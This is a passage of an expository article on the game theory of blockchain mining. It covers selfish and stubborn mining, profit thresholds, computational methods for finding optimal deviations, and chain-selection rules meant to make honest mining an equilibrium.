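# Longest-chain rules that make honest mining an equilibrium: tie-breaking, late-block penalties and lead thresholds

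## What game do miners play, and when is honest mining an equilibrium?

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers keep in common, with no central operator. The best-known example is Bitcoin, a digital currency that Nakamoto (2008) proposed in *Bitcoin*. Participants called miners use computing power to compete for the right to add entries to the record, and they collect newly issued coins when they succeed. The rules ask every miner to add to the longest version of the record and to publish each addition at once. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a miner with less than half of the computing power can earn more by keeping some additions secret for a while. For several years before that, most people had assumed that miners who only want money would follow the rules as long as none of them held more than half. Researchers have since proposed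 other rules for choosing between rival versions of the record, hoping to remove the gain from secrecy. Judging these proposals requires a precise account of what miners can do and what they want.

### Blocks, forks and the longest chain

Miners record transactions in batches called blocks. Each block names one earlier block as its parent, except the genesis block, which every copy of the software contains from the start. The parent links from any block lead back to the genesis block, and the blocks along the way form a chain. If two blocks name the same parent, the chain has a fork, where competing branches begin, and the blocks together form a tree with the genesis block at its root.

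Forks are dangerous because the branches can contradict each other. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains Lectures #8*, gives the example of a Tesla dealer who hands over the car once the payment looks settled. If miners later move to a branch that lacks the payment, the buyer has both the car and the money. Miners therefore need a chain-selection rule, which determines which branch they extend. In Bitcoin, they extend the longest chain. (Strictly, they extend the chain that took the most computing work, which is also the longest if the puzzles on each branch are equally hard.) If two or more branches tie for longest, a Bitcoin miner keeps to the one it heard of first. Ties also happen by accident, because a block takes about ten minutes to find and some seconds to spread. Eyal and Sirer put the frequency of accidental forks in 2013 at about one in every 60 blocks.

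Bitcoin uses proof of work to decide who adds the next block. A vote among accounts would not work in a network that anyone can join because, as Roughgarden points out in *Foundations of Blockchains Lectures #9*, one participant can create any number of identities for free. In proof of work, a miner assembles a block, inserts an arbitrary number, and feeds the result to a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of all the guessing, which is called its mining power, α.

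A miner includes the parent's identifier in the input to the hash function, so it commits to a parent before knowing whether the guess will succeed and cannot move a finished block elsewhere in the tree. It can still choose when to show the block to others. The miner earns new coins plus the block's transaction fees if the block ends up on the longest chain, and nothing if the block is left out, in which case it is called an orphan.

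### The mining game

Most of the literature studies a stripped-down version of all this. Bahrani and Weinberg (2023), in *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, call theirs the Nakamoto Consensus Game. It has n miners, and miner i has mining power α_i, with the powers adding up to one. Time runs in periods, and each period goes as follows:

1. A lottery picks one miner, choosing miner i with probability α_i, independently of everything that happened before. The winner creates exactly one block.
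2. The winner chooses the parent, which may be any published block or any block of its own that it has kept secret.
3. Every miner decides which of its unpublished blocks to publish, if any. Whatever it publishes reaches all the others at once.

A miner is honest if it extends the chain the rule prescribes and publishes each block as soon as it finds it. Withholding means keeping a block secret to publish it later.

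Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, give a good argument for counting time in blocks. The time a miner has already spent searching doesn't affect how soon the next block will come, so a rational miner has no reason to change its plan until somebody finds one. The game also leaves out the cost of mining, which Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018) justify in *On profitability of selfish mining*. A miner's machines run at full capacity whatever it does with the blocks, so the electricity bill is the same under every strategy and only revenue needs comparing. Instant communication is the least justified assumption, and it matters below.

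Suppose miner A has 40% of the mining power, miners B and C have 30% each, and the lottery picks them in the order B, C, A, B, C, A, C, A, B, A. If all three mine honestly, the ten blocks form a single chain in which A owns four blocks and B and C own three each.

Now suppose A deviates once by keeping block 3 secret. B can see only blocks 1 and 2, so when B finds block 4, B attaches it to block 2. A then immediately publishes block 3. The public tree now has two branches of three blocks each, one ending in A's block 3 and the other in B's block 4. C finds block 5 and has to choose which branch to extend. That branch becomes the longest, all three miners work on it honestly from then on, and the block at the end of the other branch is an orphan.

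| | A's blocks | B's blocks | C's blocks | Length of longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mine honestly | 4 (40%) | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) | 10 |
| A withholds block 3, C extends A's branch | 4 (44.4%) | 2 (22.2%) | 3 (33.3%) | 9 |
| A withholds block 3, C extends B's branch | 3 (33.3%) | 3 (33.3%) | 3 (33.3%) | 9 |

### Why miners care about a share

In this example, A never ends up with more than four blocks. Any gain in its share comes entirely from the chain being shorter. Bitcoin pays per block, not by share, so that gain alone doesn't explain why A would bother.

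The reason is difficulty adjustment. After every 2,016 blocks on the longest chain, Bitcoin's software compares the time they took with a goal of two weeks and adjusts the puzzle difficulty accordingly. The calculation ignores orphans, as Roughgarden (2021) stresses in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #10*. If miners find 4,032 blocks in two weeks and half become orphans, the software sets the same difficulty as if they had found 2,016 and kept them all. The longest chain therefore grows at a steady rate in the long run, whatever the miners do. At 3.125 bitcoins per block, the reward in force in February 2025, that comes to 6,300 new bitcoins every two weeks. No miner can increase this total for long, so a miner who wants to earn more must take a larger share of it. If A could repeat the favourable outcome in the table forever, the puzzles would become easier until the chain grew at its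 old speed, and A would collect about 4.4 blocks in the time it used to take to collect four.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove that no strategy beats honest mining as long as the difficulty stays fixed. A miner's hardware fixes the average rate at which it finds blocks, each block pays at most once, and an honest miner among honest miners gets paid for every one. Withholding blocks can only lose some of those payments, so it becomes profitable only after the difficulty has fallen. For a miner with 10% of the power, whose block attracts 90% of the other miners' power in a tie, they calculate that recovering the early losses takes about ten weeks. They also show that after the adjustment, a miner's share is equivalent to its revenue per unit of time. They had criticised earlier authors for using the share as a measure without justification, and this result justifies it, but only for a patient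 miner. A miner who plans to leave within a month has less to gain from withholding than its long-run share would suggest.

Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2025) point out in *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards* that maximising a miner's share is equivalent to maximising its profit per unit of time when block rewards are the only income, but the two goals can differ when fees fluctuate.

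With that understood, the payoff is easy to write down. Let R_i(t) be the fraction of blocks in the longest chain after period t that belong to miner i. If the longest chain is not unique at that moment, Bahrani and Weinberg use the fraction from the last period in which it was. Miner i's relative reward is then

u_i = E[ lim inf R_i(t) as t → ∞ ],

where E stands for the expected value over all the randomness in the game. The limit inferior, "lim inf", is there because an ordinary limit need not exist. Imagine a miner that alternates between honest mining and publishing nothing at all, and makes each phase a hundred times as long as everything before it. Its share climbs to nearly α_i, sinks to nearly zero, climbs again, and never settles. The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, here a number near zero. A deviation thus gets no credit for a good spell that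 it cannot sustain. Bahrani and Weinberg treat the distinction as a formality, because they and their predecessors look only at strategies for which the limit exists. Someone who wants to prove that no strategy whatever beats honest mining does not have that luxury.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Applying this to mining first requires knowing what miners earn when nobody deviates.

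If everyone mines honestly, each new block extends the one existing chain, and every miner sees it before the next period begins, so no fork arises. After t periods the chain has t blocks (excluding the genesis block), and R_i(t) is the fraction of the first t lotteries that miner i won. The lotteries are independent and miner i wins each with probability α_i, so by the strong law of large numbers R_i(t) converges to α_i with probability one. Its limit inferior is therefore also α_i, and u_i = α_i.

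R_i(t) converges slowly. Its standard deviation is √(α_i(1 − α_i)/t), which for a miner with 30% of the power is 14 percentage points after ten blocks and one point after 2,016. The exact 40–30–30 split in the example would occur in about one in thirteen ten-block runs.

Honest mining is therefore an equilibrium exactly when, for every miner i and every strategy that i might adopt while all the others mine honestly, u_i is at most α_i. One profitable strategy refutes the claim, but a proof has to cover every strategy, including those that keep several secret branches at once or abandon and resume them on any schedule. The condition considers only one deviator at a time, so it does not cover two miners who deviate independently. Eyal and Sirer treat a pool, a group of miners who work together and split the proceeds, as a single agent, so α_i can stand for the power of a whole pool.

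Whether honest mining is an equilibrium depends on how much mining power the largest miner has. The profit threshold is the smallest share of mining power at which some deviation earns more than honest mining. It cannot exceed one half, because a majority miner can ignore everybody else's blocks and still end up with the longest chain. *Blockchain Mining Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2016) separates a miner's choice of which block to build on from the choice of when to publish. In its immediate-release game, miners must publish every block at once but may choose any parent. Honest mining is then an equilibrium if no miner has more than 36.1% of the power, and a miner with more than 45.5% always deviates. The paper's experiments put the dividing line near 42%. In its strategic-release game, miners can also hold blocks back, though everyone learns at once that a block exists.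 The paper's proof that honest mining is an equilibrium in this game covers only cases where no miner has more than 30.8%.

Both games give miners more information than they have in practice, where they cannot see withheld blocks. For the ordinary longest-chain rule with hidden blocks, Roughgarden puts the threshold at roughly a third of total mining power if the deviator loses every tie. If the deviator wins every tie, the threshold is zero, so even a tiny miner does better by withholding. The proposed chain-selection rules are meant to raise the threshold toward one half.

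### On the path and off it

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan. It covers situations that arise when everyone complies, which are on path, and situations that only a deviation can bring about, which are off path. When all miners are honest and communication is instant, the chain never forks, and under any sensible rule miners extend its last block. Rules for handling forks therefore differ only off path. For example, a rule might have miners keep to the branch they heard of first, toss a coin between equally long branches, or stay on their branch until a rival is five blocks longer. On path, all three rules produce the same chain, and each miner earns α_i.

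Those differences nevertheless determine whether a deviation is profitable. In the ten-block example, A's share depends on C's instruction for period 5. Honest mining would have earned A 40%. A's share rises to 44.4% if C extends A's branch and falls to 33.3% if C extends B's. If C tosses a fair coin, A gets 38.9% on average, slightly less than from honest mining. One run of ten blocks doesn't establish long-run profit, but it does show that incentives depend on how ties are broken. When Roughgarden analyses whether the longest chain is safe against miners bent on disruption, he assumes that ties are broken in the worst possible way, on the grounds that guarantees so important should not depend on a tie-breaking rule.

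The designer of a rule has few ways to influence behavior off the equilibrium path. In many games, the other players can deter a deviator by punishing it afterwards. Miners canneasily do this because, as Bahrani and Weinberg note, a miner can hide which blocks share an owner by using a new key for each one. C sees two branches and when each arrived, but not who withheld which blocks, and it can punish only by extending one branch instead of the other. If A's block was late because of a slow connection, this punishes an honest miner. In the game with instant communication, such innocent forks do not occur, so a rule can penalize late blocks with any severity. On the real network these forks are routine, and miners find themselves off the equilibrium path without anyone having cheated.

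## Why does the ordinary longest-chain rule reward withholding?

Under the ordinary rule, miners switch to a longer branch as soon as they see one, no matter how long its owner withheld it. A miner with a secret branch can therefore let others extend the public chain, then publish a longer branch and make them abandon the blocks they added. Users of a Bitcoin forum had suggested that large miners might do this, according to Sapirshtein and colleagues. Eyal and Sirer later turned the idea into a complete strategy, selfish mining, and calculated what it earns.

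One miner, A, withholds blocks while everyone else mines honestly. A's lead is the number of blocks by which its secret branch exceeds the public one. A decides what to do based only on its lead and whether a tie is in progress.

### From a lead of one to a long lead

At first there is one public chain and A has no hidden blocks. If another miner finds the next block, A accepts it and mines on top of it, as an honest miner would. If A finds the next block, it keeps the block secret and starts mining on top of it. Nobody has lost anything yet, but A is risking a reward it would have secured by publishing.

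A now has a lead of one block. With probability α it finds the next block, and the lead grows to two. With probability 1 − α someone else finds the next block and adds it to the public chain, at the same height as A's secret block. A then publishes its block at once, creating a tie between two one-block branches.

In the tie, A works on its own block. A share γ of the other miners' power works on A's block too, and the rest works on the rival block. The next block settles the matter:

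- With probability α, A finds it and publishes immediately. A gets two blocks, and the rival block becomes an orphan.
- With probability γ(1 − α), another miner finds it on A's branch. A and that miner get one block each, and the rival block becomes an orphan.
- With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), another miner finds it on the rival branch. The others get two blocks and A loses its own.

That last outcome is the only event in the whole strategy that costs A a block.

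Once A has a lead of two, it is safe. When the others find a block, A publishes both of its secret blocks. A's branch then has two blocks and the others' has one, so under the longest-chain rule every miner switches to A's branch, and the others' block becomes an orphan.

With a lead of three or more, A can safely keep withholding. Each time the others find a block, A publishes its oldest secret block and keeps mining at the hidden end of its branch. A has less than half of the power, so its lead eventually falls to two, and the episode ends as before. Because A publishes everything before the others can catch up, they lose every block they found during this phase and A loses none.

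Under Bitcoin's first-seen rule, γ depends on how fast A can spread its block. A releases its block only in response to somebody else's, but Eyal and Sirer argue that it can still bring γ close to one by connecting many computers without mining power to the network. These computers listen for the rival block, refuse to pass it on and spread A's block instead. Nayak, Kumar and colleagues, in *Stubborn Mining*, estimated γ for an attacker with 21% of the total mining power, using the distribution of that power in May 2015. They got 0.92 if the attacker wins every race between different pools, and 0.45 if it wins only the races between the large pools and the small miners.

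### What selfish mining earns

Eyal and Sirer work out how often the system is in each state. Let p₁ be the fraction of periods in which A has a lead of one:

p₁ = α(1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α² + 2α³)

If p₁ is the fraction of periods in which miner A has a lead of one block, then A has no secret block in a fraction p₁/α of periods, is in a tie in a fraction (1 − α)p₁, and has a lead of k blocks, for k of two or more, in a fraction (α/(1 − α))^(k−1) · p₁. With 30% of the mining power (α = 0.3), A has no secret block 57.6% of the time, a lead of one 17.3% of the time, a tie 12.1%, a lead of two 7.4%, and a longer lead 5.6%.

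Multiplying these frequencies by the blocks that each side collects gives A's relative reward:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

The formula holds for α up to one half, and it matched Eyal and Sirer's simulation of 1,000 equally powerful miners. For α = 0.3 and γ = 1/2, the numerator is 0.1788 and the denominator 0.547, so R is 32.7%. The next table shows how this figure arises over 10,000 blocks, of which A finds 3,000 and the others 7,000.

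| How a block becomes an orphan | Others' blocks lost | A's blocks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tie, then A finds the next block | 363 | 0 |
| Tie, then another miner extends A's branch | 424 | 0 |
| Tie, then another miner extends the rival branch | 0 | 424 |
| Others find a block while A leads by two | 519 | 0 |
| Others find a block while A leads by three or more | 389 | 0 |
| Total | 1,695 | 424 |

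A keeps 2,576 of the 7,881 blocks on the longest chain, fewer than the 3,000 it would have had from honest mining. Its share of the chain is still larger than under honest mining, because A lost 14% of its blocks while the others lost 24% of theirs.

If both sides lost blocks in proportion to their mining power, their shares would not change. Withholding is therefore profitable exactly when the others lose more than (1 − α)/α blocks for each block A loses. At α = 0.3 this threshold is 2.33, and the actual ratio in the table is 4.0.

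Take one episode, starting when A hides its first block. A loses that block with probability (1 − α)²(1 − γ), because another miner has to force a tie and the rival branch then has to win it. The average number of blocks that the others lose is

(1 − α)(α + γ(1 − α)) + α · (1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

The term before the plus sign is the probability of a tie that A's branch wins. After the plus sign, α is the chance of getting from a lead of one to a lead of two, and (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) is the average number of blocks the others then find before A publishes the last of its branch. Requiring the others' loss to exceed (1 − α)/α times A's loss, and simplifying, leaves

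α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ),

which is Eyal and Sirer's threshold.

| γ | Profit threshold of selfish mining | Relative reward of a miner with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 27.3% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 32.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 38.1% |

The threshold is zero at γ = 1 because A then never loses a block. Eyal and Sirer propose that miners choose randomly between equally long branches, which sets γ to 1/2 and the threshold to 1/4. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026) point out in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* that the threshold is also 1/4 if all miners follow one shared coin toss.

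Above the threshold, A's share grows faster than its power. At γ = 1/2, a pool with 30% of the power earns 1.09 times what its members would get from honest mining, and a pool with 40% earns 1.31 times. Eyal and Sirer concluded that miners would join a selfish pool until it held a majority. That has not happened to Bitcoin. Mueller-Frank and colleagues report that observers have seen little selfish mining there in more than sixteen years, although they cite evidence consistent with it on smaller currencies, especially Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. The incentive alone is therefore not enough to predict what pool operators will do.

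### Winning ties and overriding

A can displace other miners' blocks by winning a tie or by overriding a public block, which means publishing a secret branch that is already longer. In the example with 30% of the power, A wins ties against 787 blocks and loses 424 of its own in the process. Overriding displaces another 908 blocks without A losing any more of its own.

Ties alone would not make withholding worthwhile for A, because its opponents lose only 1.9 blocks in ties for each one A loses, and A needs them to lose 2.33. A could instead hide a single block and, if it found a second before anyone else found one, publish both immediately. It would get into the same ties but never override anything, so the term for leads of two or more would disappear from the calculation above. The threshold would then rise from 1/4 to 1/3 at γ = 1/2, and from 1/3 to 1/2 at γ = 0.

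A tie-breaking rule cannot achieve the same thing, because it applies only when branches are equally long. When A publishes two blocks against one, the length comparison has already settled which branch miners extend. The most that any tie-breaking rule can do is send every other miner to the rival branch, which is the case γ = 0. (A will still work on its own branch and win some ties by itself.)

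Suppose that γ is 0 and A has exactly a third of the power. Out of nine episodes, an average of six end in a tie, of which A wins two and loses four. In the other three, A gets a lead of two, and the others lose an average of two blocks per episode by the time A has published everything. In total, the others lose eight blocks, six of them to overriding, and A loses four. A miner with a third of the power breaks even when the others lose twice as many blocks as it does, so A breaks even here. With slightly more power it makes a profit, even though no other miner helps it in a tie.

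A 2025 post on the developers' forum Delving Bitcoin, *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, derives this case step by step and also simulates it. In one run, a selfish miner with 40% of the mining power held 46.9% of the chain after 100 days, compared with 48.4% under the formula. The simulation includes the time blocks take to travel, which the formula leaves out, and its threshold was between 36% and 37%, slightly above one third but still far below one half.

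The rules proposed since then differ in which of the two gains they try to reduce. Rules for choosing between equally long branches, such as a coin toss, affect only ties. *Publish Or Perish* has miners disregard blocks published too late, so a secret branch can lose its advantage while A withholds it. Mueller-Frank and colleagues propose inertial mining, in which miners stay on their branch until a rival is I blocks longer. If I is five, a secret branch of two blocks no longer overrides a public branch of one. The rule uses shared randomness to settle forks in which neither branch has the required lead.

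### Better deviations, and a limit on all of them

A rule that makes selfish mining unprofitable may still fail against something cleverer. Nayak and colleagues found several improvements by making A less willing to give up, and called the results stubborn mining. They tried three changes, separately and in combination:

- A lead-stubborn miner does not cash in when its lead shrinks from two to one. It publishes just enough to match the public branch, which splits the other miners between two branches and keeps its last block hidden.
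- An equal-fork-stubborn miner that finds the next block during a tie hides that block too, and goes on with a lead of one.
- A trail-stubborn miner keeps working on its own branch after the public one has overtaken it, up to some set number of blocks behind. This breaks even the instruction to extend the longest chain.

Nayak and colleagues simulated these strategies for many values of α and γ and found that selfish mining was the best of them only in a narrow range of those values. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, for example, selfish mining gives A about 56% of the chain, and the best stubborn strategy gives A about 65%. The advantage depends heavily on γ. Finkbeiner, Najd and colleagues report in a survey, *SoK*, that when γ is at most 0.3, the best stubborn variant improves on selfish mining by only about 1.4% for miners with 33% to 45% of the power.

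No single variant was best everywhere, and Nayak and colleagues did not claim to have covered every strategy. Sapirshtein and colleagues computed near-optimal strategies and found that, at γ = 0, a miner with a third of the power can earn 33.7% of the rewards, while selfish mining only breaks even. The true threshold for profitable withholding is therefore slightly below one third.

There is nevertheless a simple limit on what any deviation can earn. Sapirshtein and colleagues prove that if all the others follow the longest-chain rule, a miner with α < 1/2 can never get a share above

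α/(1 − α).

They argue that A cannot do better than use each of its blocks to displace one block of somebody else's. Whenever an honest miner finds a block, it adds the block to the end of a longest public chain and publishes it, which makes the longest chain one block longer. After T periods, the honest miners have found about (1 − α)T blocks, so the longest chain must be at least that long, whatever A has done. A has found only about αT blocks, so even if all of them are on the chain, its share is at most α/(1 − α). This argument holds however miners break ties.

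The limit is 11.1% for a miner with 10% of the mining power, 42.9% for one with 30%, and 66.7% for one with 40%. The last figure is slightly above the 65% that stubborn mining reached at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, a miner can reach the limit exactly by hiding every block it finds and releasing one each time the others find one. All the others move to the released block, so each of the miner's blocks survives and displaces one of theirs.

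Sapirshtein and colleagues say that ordinary selfish mining reaches the limit at γ = 1, but Eyal and Sirer's formula gives a miner with 30% of the power only 38.1% of the rewards. Selfish mining falls short because it sometimes uses two blocks to displace one, for instance when it publishes a lead of two. At γ = 0, even the best strategies stay well below the limit. For a miner with 47.5% of the power, the limit is 90.5%, selfish mining earns 78.3%, and the best strategy that Sapirshtein and colleagues computed earns 80.2%.

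## How can a rule be tested against every deviation?

A rule that defeats selfish mining does not necessarily make honest mining an equilibrium. If miners toss a coin to choose between equally long branches, selfish mining loses money for anyone with less than 25% of the mining power, but Sapirshtein and colleagues found a different strategy that is profitable from 23.21% upward. A lead threshold must also be tested against other strategies. Mueller-Frank and colleagues consider it easy to see that selfish mining fails once the required lead is large enough, and the hard part of their proof deals with every other strategy a miner could try.

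An equilibrium test considers only one deviating miner, A. The honest miners hide nothing and follow a known rule, so together they behave like one opponent with power 1 − α, and the game becomes a decision problem for A. A doesn't need to randomise, because a randomised strategy can beat honest mining only if one of the strategies it mixes does. But A still has infinitely many strategies, because each move may depend on the entire history of the block tree.

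### Why the one-step check fails

The standard shortcut for long games is to check only one-step deviations, which change a single move and then return to the prescribed strategy. If no one-step deviation is profitable in any situation that can arise, then no deviation is profitable. Dall'Ara explains why in lecture notes on repeated games. Suppose a deviation that changes infinitely many moves is profitable. If payoffs in the distant future count for almost nothing, the player can return to the prescribed strategy at some late date and keep part of the gain, so a deviation with finitely many changes is profitable too. An argument for finite games then shows that some single change must be profitable by itself.

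This reasoning needs "continuity at infinity", meaning that events far enough ahead barely affect the total payoff. A long-run share lacks this property because it depends only on the distant future. In the ten-block example, A had 40% of the power and at best ended up with four blocks out of nine. If A mines honestly from then on, it can expect 400 of 999 blocks after 1,000 periods, or 40.04%. After a million periods it can expect 40.00004%, and in the limit the gain is zero. The same is true of a thousand such deviations. The ordinary longest-chain rule therefore passes the one-step check, even though a miner with 40% of the power profits substantially by deviating forever.

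A long-run share can also take a very long time to settle. In *The Convergence Rates of Blockchain Mining Games*, Jofré, Pardo and colleagues (2021) studied two miners who publish every block immediately but choose freely which block to build on. Some strategies in this game take time exponential in their parameters to converge. Bitcoin halves its block reward about every four years, so a model with a fixed reward is hard to defend if convergence takes longer than that.

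### Turning a share into a sum

Sapirshtein and colleagues got around the difficulty by computation. They describe the race between A and everyone else by a state (a, h, fork), where a is the number of blocks A has built since the branches separated and h is the number the others have built. In each state, A has up to four actions:

| Action | When A can take it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Always | A abandons its a blocks, and the others are paid for their h blocks |
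| Override | a > h | A publishes h + 1 blocks and is paid for them, and the others' h blocks become orphans |
| Match | a ≥ h, and the others have just found a block | A publishes h blocks and creates a tie |
| Wait | Always | A publishes nothing and keeps mining on its own branch |

The third entry of the state, fork, records whether A can match. It is "relevant" if the others found the latest block. It is "irrelevant" if A found it, because by then every honest miner has seen the rival branch and, under the first-seen rule, will stay on it. It is "active" if a tie is already in progress.

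A policy assigns an action to every state. An honest miner overrides at (1, 0) and adopts at (0, 1), whereas a selfish miner waits at (1, 0). Software for finding the best policy in a Markov decision process like this one has existed for decades, but it works only when payoffs add up over time. A's share is a ratio of two running totals, so the value of one more block depends on everything that came before.

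The solution is to guess the best achievable share, ρ, and charge it as a fee. A receives one point for each of its own blocks that joins the chain and pays ρ points for every block that joins, whoever owns it. If x of A's blocks and y of the others' join, A's profit is

x − ρ(x + y) = (1 − ρ)x − ρy.

These profits are additive. If the best policy makes a positive average profit, A can get a share above ρ, and if it makes a loss, A cannot reach ρ. If its average profit is exactly zero, ρ is the highest share A can get, and that policy is optimal.

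For example, when a miner with 30% of the power mines selfishly and coin tosses decide ties, 2,576 of its blocks and 5,305 of the others' join the chain out of every 10,000 found. A fee of 0.30 leaves the miner a profit of about 212 points, and a fee of 0.35 leaves it a loss of about 182. Its profit is zero at a fee of 0.327, which is its share of the chain's blocks. For a known strategy, simple division gives the same share, but the fee method also works when the best strategy is unknown. The best profit falls as the fee rises, so Sapirshtein and colleagues start with the interval from 0 to 1, solve the process for the fee in the middle, and keep the half that contains the fee at which the best profit is zero. They reach their chosen precision after about twenty halvings.

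*Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar, 2020) replaced this series of problems with a single one that ends at a random time. *When Should Selfish Miners Double-Spend?* (2025) still uses the original formulation.

Under the computed policies, A sometimes keeps mining on its own branch after falling behind, as a trail-stubborn miner does, but how far behind it will fall before giving up depends on the length of its branch. If A has 35% of the mining power and the others never help it in a tie, it continues with one secret block until the others have three, and with four blocks of its own until they have seven. A rule that stops selfish mining could still leave these attempts to catch up profitable.

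### What the computation guarantees

Branches can grow to any length, so the process has infinitely many states, but the software can handle only finitely many. Sapirshtein and colleagues stop the race when either branch reaches a set length (75 or 95 blocks in their calculations) and solve two versions of the problem. In the first, A has to adopt at the cut-off, so it can earn no more than in the full process. In the second, A also receives a bonus larger than anything it could have earned by continuing. The true value lies between the two results, and the gap closes as the cut-off grows.

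The generous version can show that honest mining is optimal. Without network delays, an honest miner acts in only two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any real deviation must differ from honest mining in at least one of them. Sapirshtein and colleagues set the fee at α and run two separate calculations, one forbidding A to override at (1, 0) and the other forbidding it to adopt at (0, 1). If A makes a loss in both despite the bonus, no policy in their model beats honest mining.

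The gap between the upper bound and what the computed policy earns is widest when the miner has close to half the mining power, which is where designers of new rules most want an answer. For a miner with α = 47.5% of the power and no help from other miners in ties, the upper bound is no tighter than the simple limit α/(1 − α), about ten percentage points above what the computed policy earns.

A cut-off can be misleading without a generous version. In the immediate-release game of *Blockchain Mining Games*, the computed threshold is 50% if A must give up once the rival branch has two blocks. It falls to 45.4% with a cut-off of three, 43.2% with five, 42.2% with ten and 41.8% with none. Someone who tested only a cut-off of two would conclude that the rule is safe against every minority miner. Jofré and colleagues stress that the protocol has no such cut-off, so a miner is free to ignore it.

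The other restriction concerns the shape of the tree. In the model of Sapirshtein and colleagues, A has one secret branch, publishes just enough blocks to match or override, and never returns to a branch it has abandoned. They prove that A gains nothing by publishing more than it needs to override, because it can wait and publish the same blocks later. For the rest, they argue informally that A had no reason to prefer an older block when it chose its current branch, and that later events do not reverse this ranking. A formal proof is impossible within their model, as they acknowledge, because block rewards become permanent at each adopt or override, whereas a miner who returned to an old branch could undo them.

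The argument is convincing for proof of work, where every block A adds to an old branch is a block it cannot add to a newer one. But the computed thresholds are exact only for a restricted set of strategies, so anyone who applies the method to a new chain-selection rule has to justify the restriction again. Under a rule with a lead threshold, for instance, everybody can keep extending a shorter branch, so the lengths a and h no longer determine which branch is winning.

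### Proof with a potential function

*Blockchain Mining Games* proves its bounds by hand. Let g* be A's average gain per block added to the chain under its best strategy. Two positions can lead to the same long-run g* but differ in current value, because A may be ahead in one and behind in the other. The paper measures this difference, in blocks, with a potential φ(a, b), where a and b are the lengths of A's branch and the others' branch. The starting position has φ(0, 0) = 0, and no position has a negative potential, because A can always give up and start again.

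The potential preserves the temporary advantages that vanish from the long-run average, so we can check A's strategy one position at a time by comparing the potentials of the positions each option leads to. In the immediate-release game, only (0, 1) needs checking. There the others have just found a block, which an honest miner accepts. Honest mining is A's best strategy exactly when φ(0, 1) = 0, which means that A gains nothing by continuing to mine against that block.

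To bound the value of fighting on, the paper uses the mathematics of a gambler playing against the odds. If A must gain n blocks on the others to get ahead, and never gives up, it succeeds with probability (α/(1 − α))ⁿ. At (0, 1) it needs two, so with 30% of the power its chance is 18%. The paper then compares positions in which both branches are longer by the same number of blocks. The extra blocks are worth at most their number times A's chance of winning the race, because A could play in exactly the same way without them. It follows that if A's best strategy is to fight on at (0, 2), then

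φ(0, 2) ≤ [2α² − (1 − α)³] / (1 − α)².

For α below 36.1%, the right-hand side is negative, which is impossible. A must therefore give up at (0, 2), and a similar bound shows that it must also give up at (0, 1).

For the strategic-release game, the paper extends the potential to positions where A has a secret lead and compares three options: keep mining, release a block, or give up. The critical comparison arises when A is exactly one block ahead and has to choose between publishing and waiting. If the others' branch has b blocks, publishing is at least as good whenever

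b(1 − 2α)² + 1 − 5α + 6α² − α³ ≥ 0.

This condition is hardest to satisfy at b = 0, when A has found a block and the other miners have not yet found a competing one. Selfish mining starts with the decision to hide that block. At b = 0, the condition holds for α up to 30.8%, which is the threshold the paper proves. This is a lower bound, somewhat under the computed threshold of just below one third, because the proof overestimates how much a tie is worth to A.

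Assuming complete information, where everyone knows of every block, does not weaken this result. Honest miners ignore announcements of hidden blocks and have none of their own for A to learn about, so A has the same choices as in the game with secrets. The paper's restriction that each miner builds at most one block at each height matters more, because it leaves a race between two branches.

### When old blocks become useful again

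Proof of stake shows how much can depend on the set of strategies. It replaces the computing contest with a lottery in which a participant's chance of adding the next block equals its share of the coins. *Proof-of-Stake Mining Games with Perfect Randomness* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2021) assumes that the lottery uses a trusted outside source of random numbers. The game is then the same as in proof of work except that creating a block takes no work, so A can choose a block's parent when publishing the block instead of when finding it.

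Suppose A wins rounds 1, 4 and 5, and the others win rounds 2 and 3. After round 3, a selfish miner would abandon block 1. In proof of stake, A can keep block 1 and wait. Once it has won round 5, it attaches block 4 to block 1 and block 5 to block 4, then publishes all three. Its three-block branch is longer than the others' two-block branch and displaces it. A proof-of-work miner would have had to choose a parent for block 4 before knowing who would win round 5, and building on block 1 would have been very risky.

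Ferreira and Weinberg calculate that a strategy built on this idea beats honest mining for α above 32.47%. They put the proof-of-work threshold at about 32.9%, based on calculations by Sapirshtein and colleagues. A participant with 32.7% of the coins therefore has a profitable deviation that would not exist in proof of work. *Fully Automated Selfish Mining Analysis in Efficient Proof Systems Blockchains* (2024) computes attacks that grow several private forks from different blocks of the main chain at once. A model with a single secret branch would not cover these attacks.

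Ferreira and Weinberg also prove that honest play is optimal for α up to 30.8%, and this proof covers every strategy. They narrow the field in stages, showing each time that A loses nothing by giving up some kind of behaviour:

- A publishes only blocks that enter the longest chain immediately.
- Among the blocks it could publish at a given place, it publishes the oldest first.
- It builds only on blocks that are currently in the longest chain.
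- Once the chain reaches certain checkpoints, A treats them as a new genesis block and never displaces them.

Ferreira and Weinberg then show that some optimal strategy is positive recurrent, meaning that A returns to a fresh start after a finite time on average. They say the earlier proof-of-work papers had assumed this. The fee method needs this property because it relies on averages over repeated episodes. In proof of stake, the property is far from obvious because A might wait indefinitely for a chance to use an old block.

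### Is the ordinary rule an equilibrium for small miners?

Mueller-Frank and colleagues write that even if every miner is small, it is "far from obvious" that the ordinary rule is an equilibrium of their game. This seems odd, given the computed thresholds of 23% and 33%.

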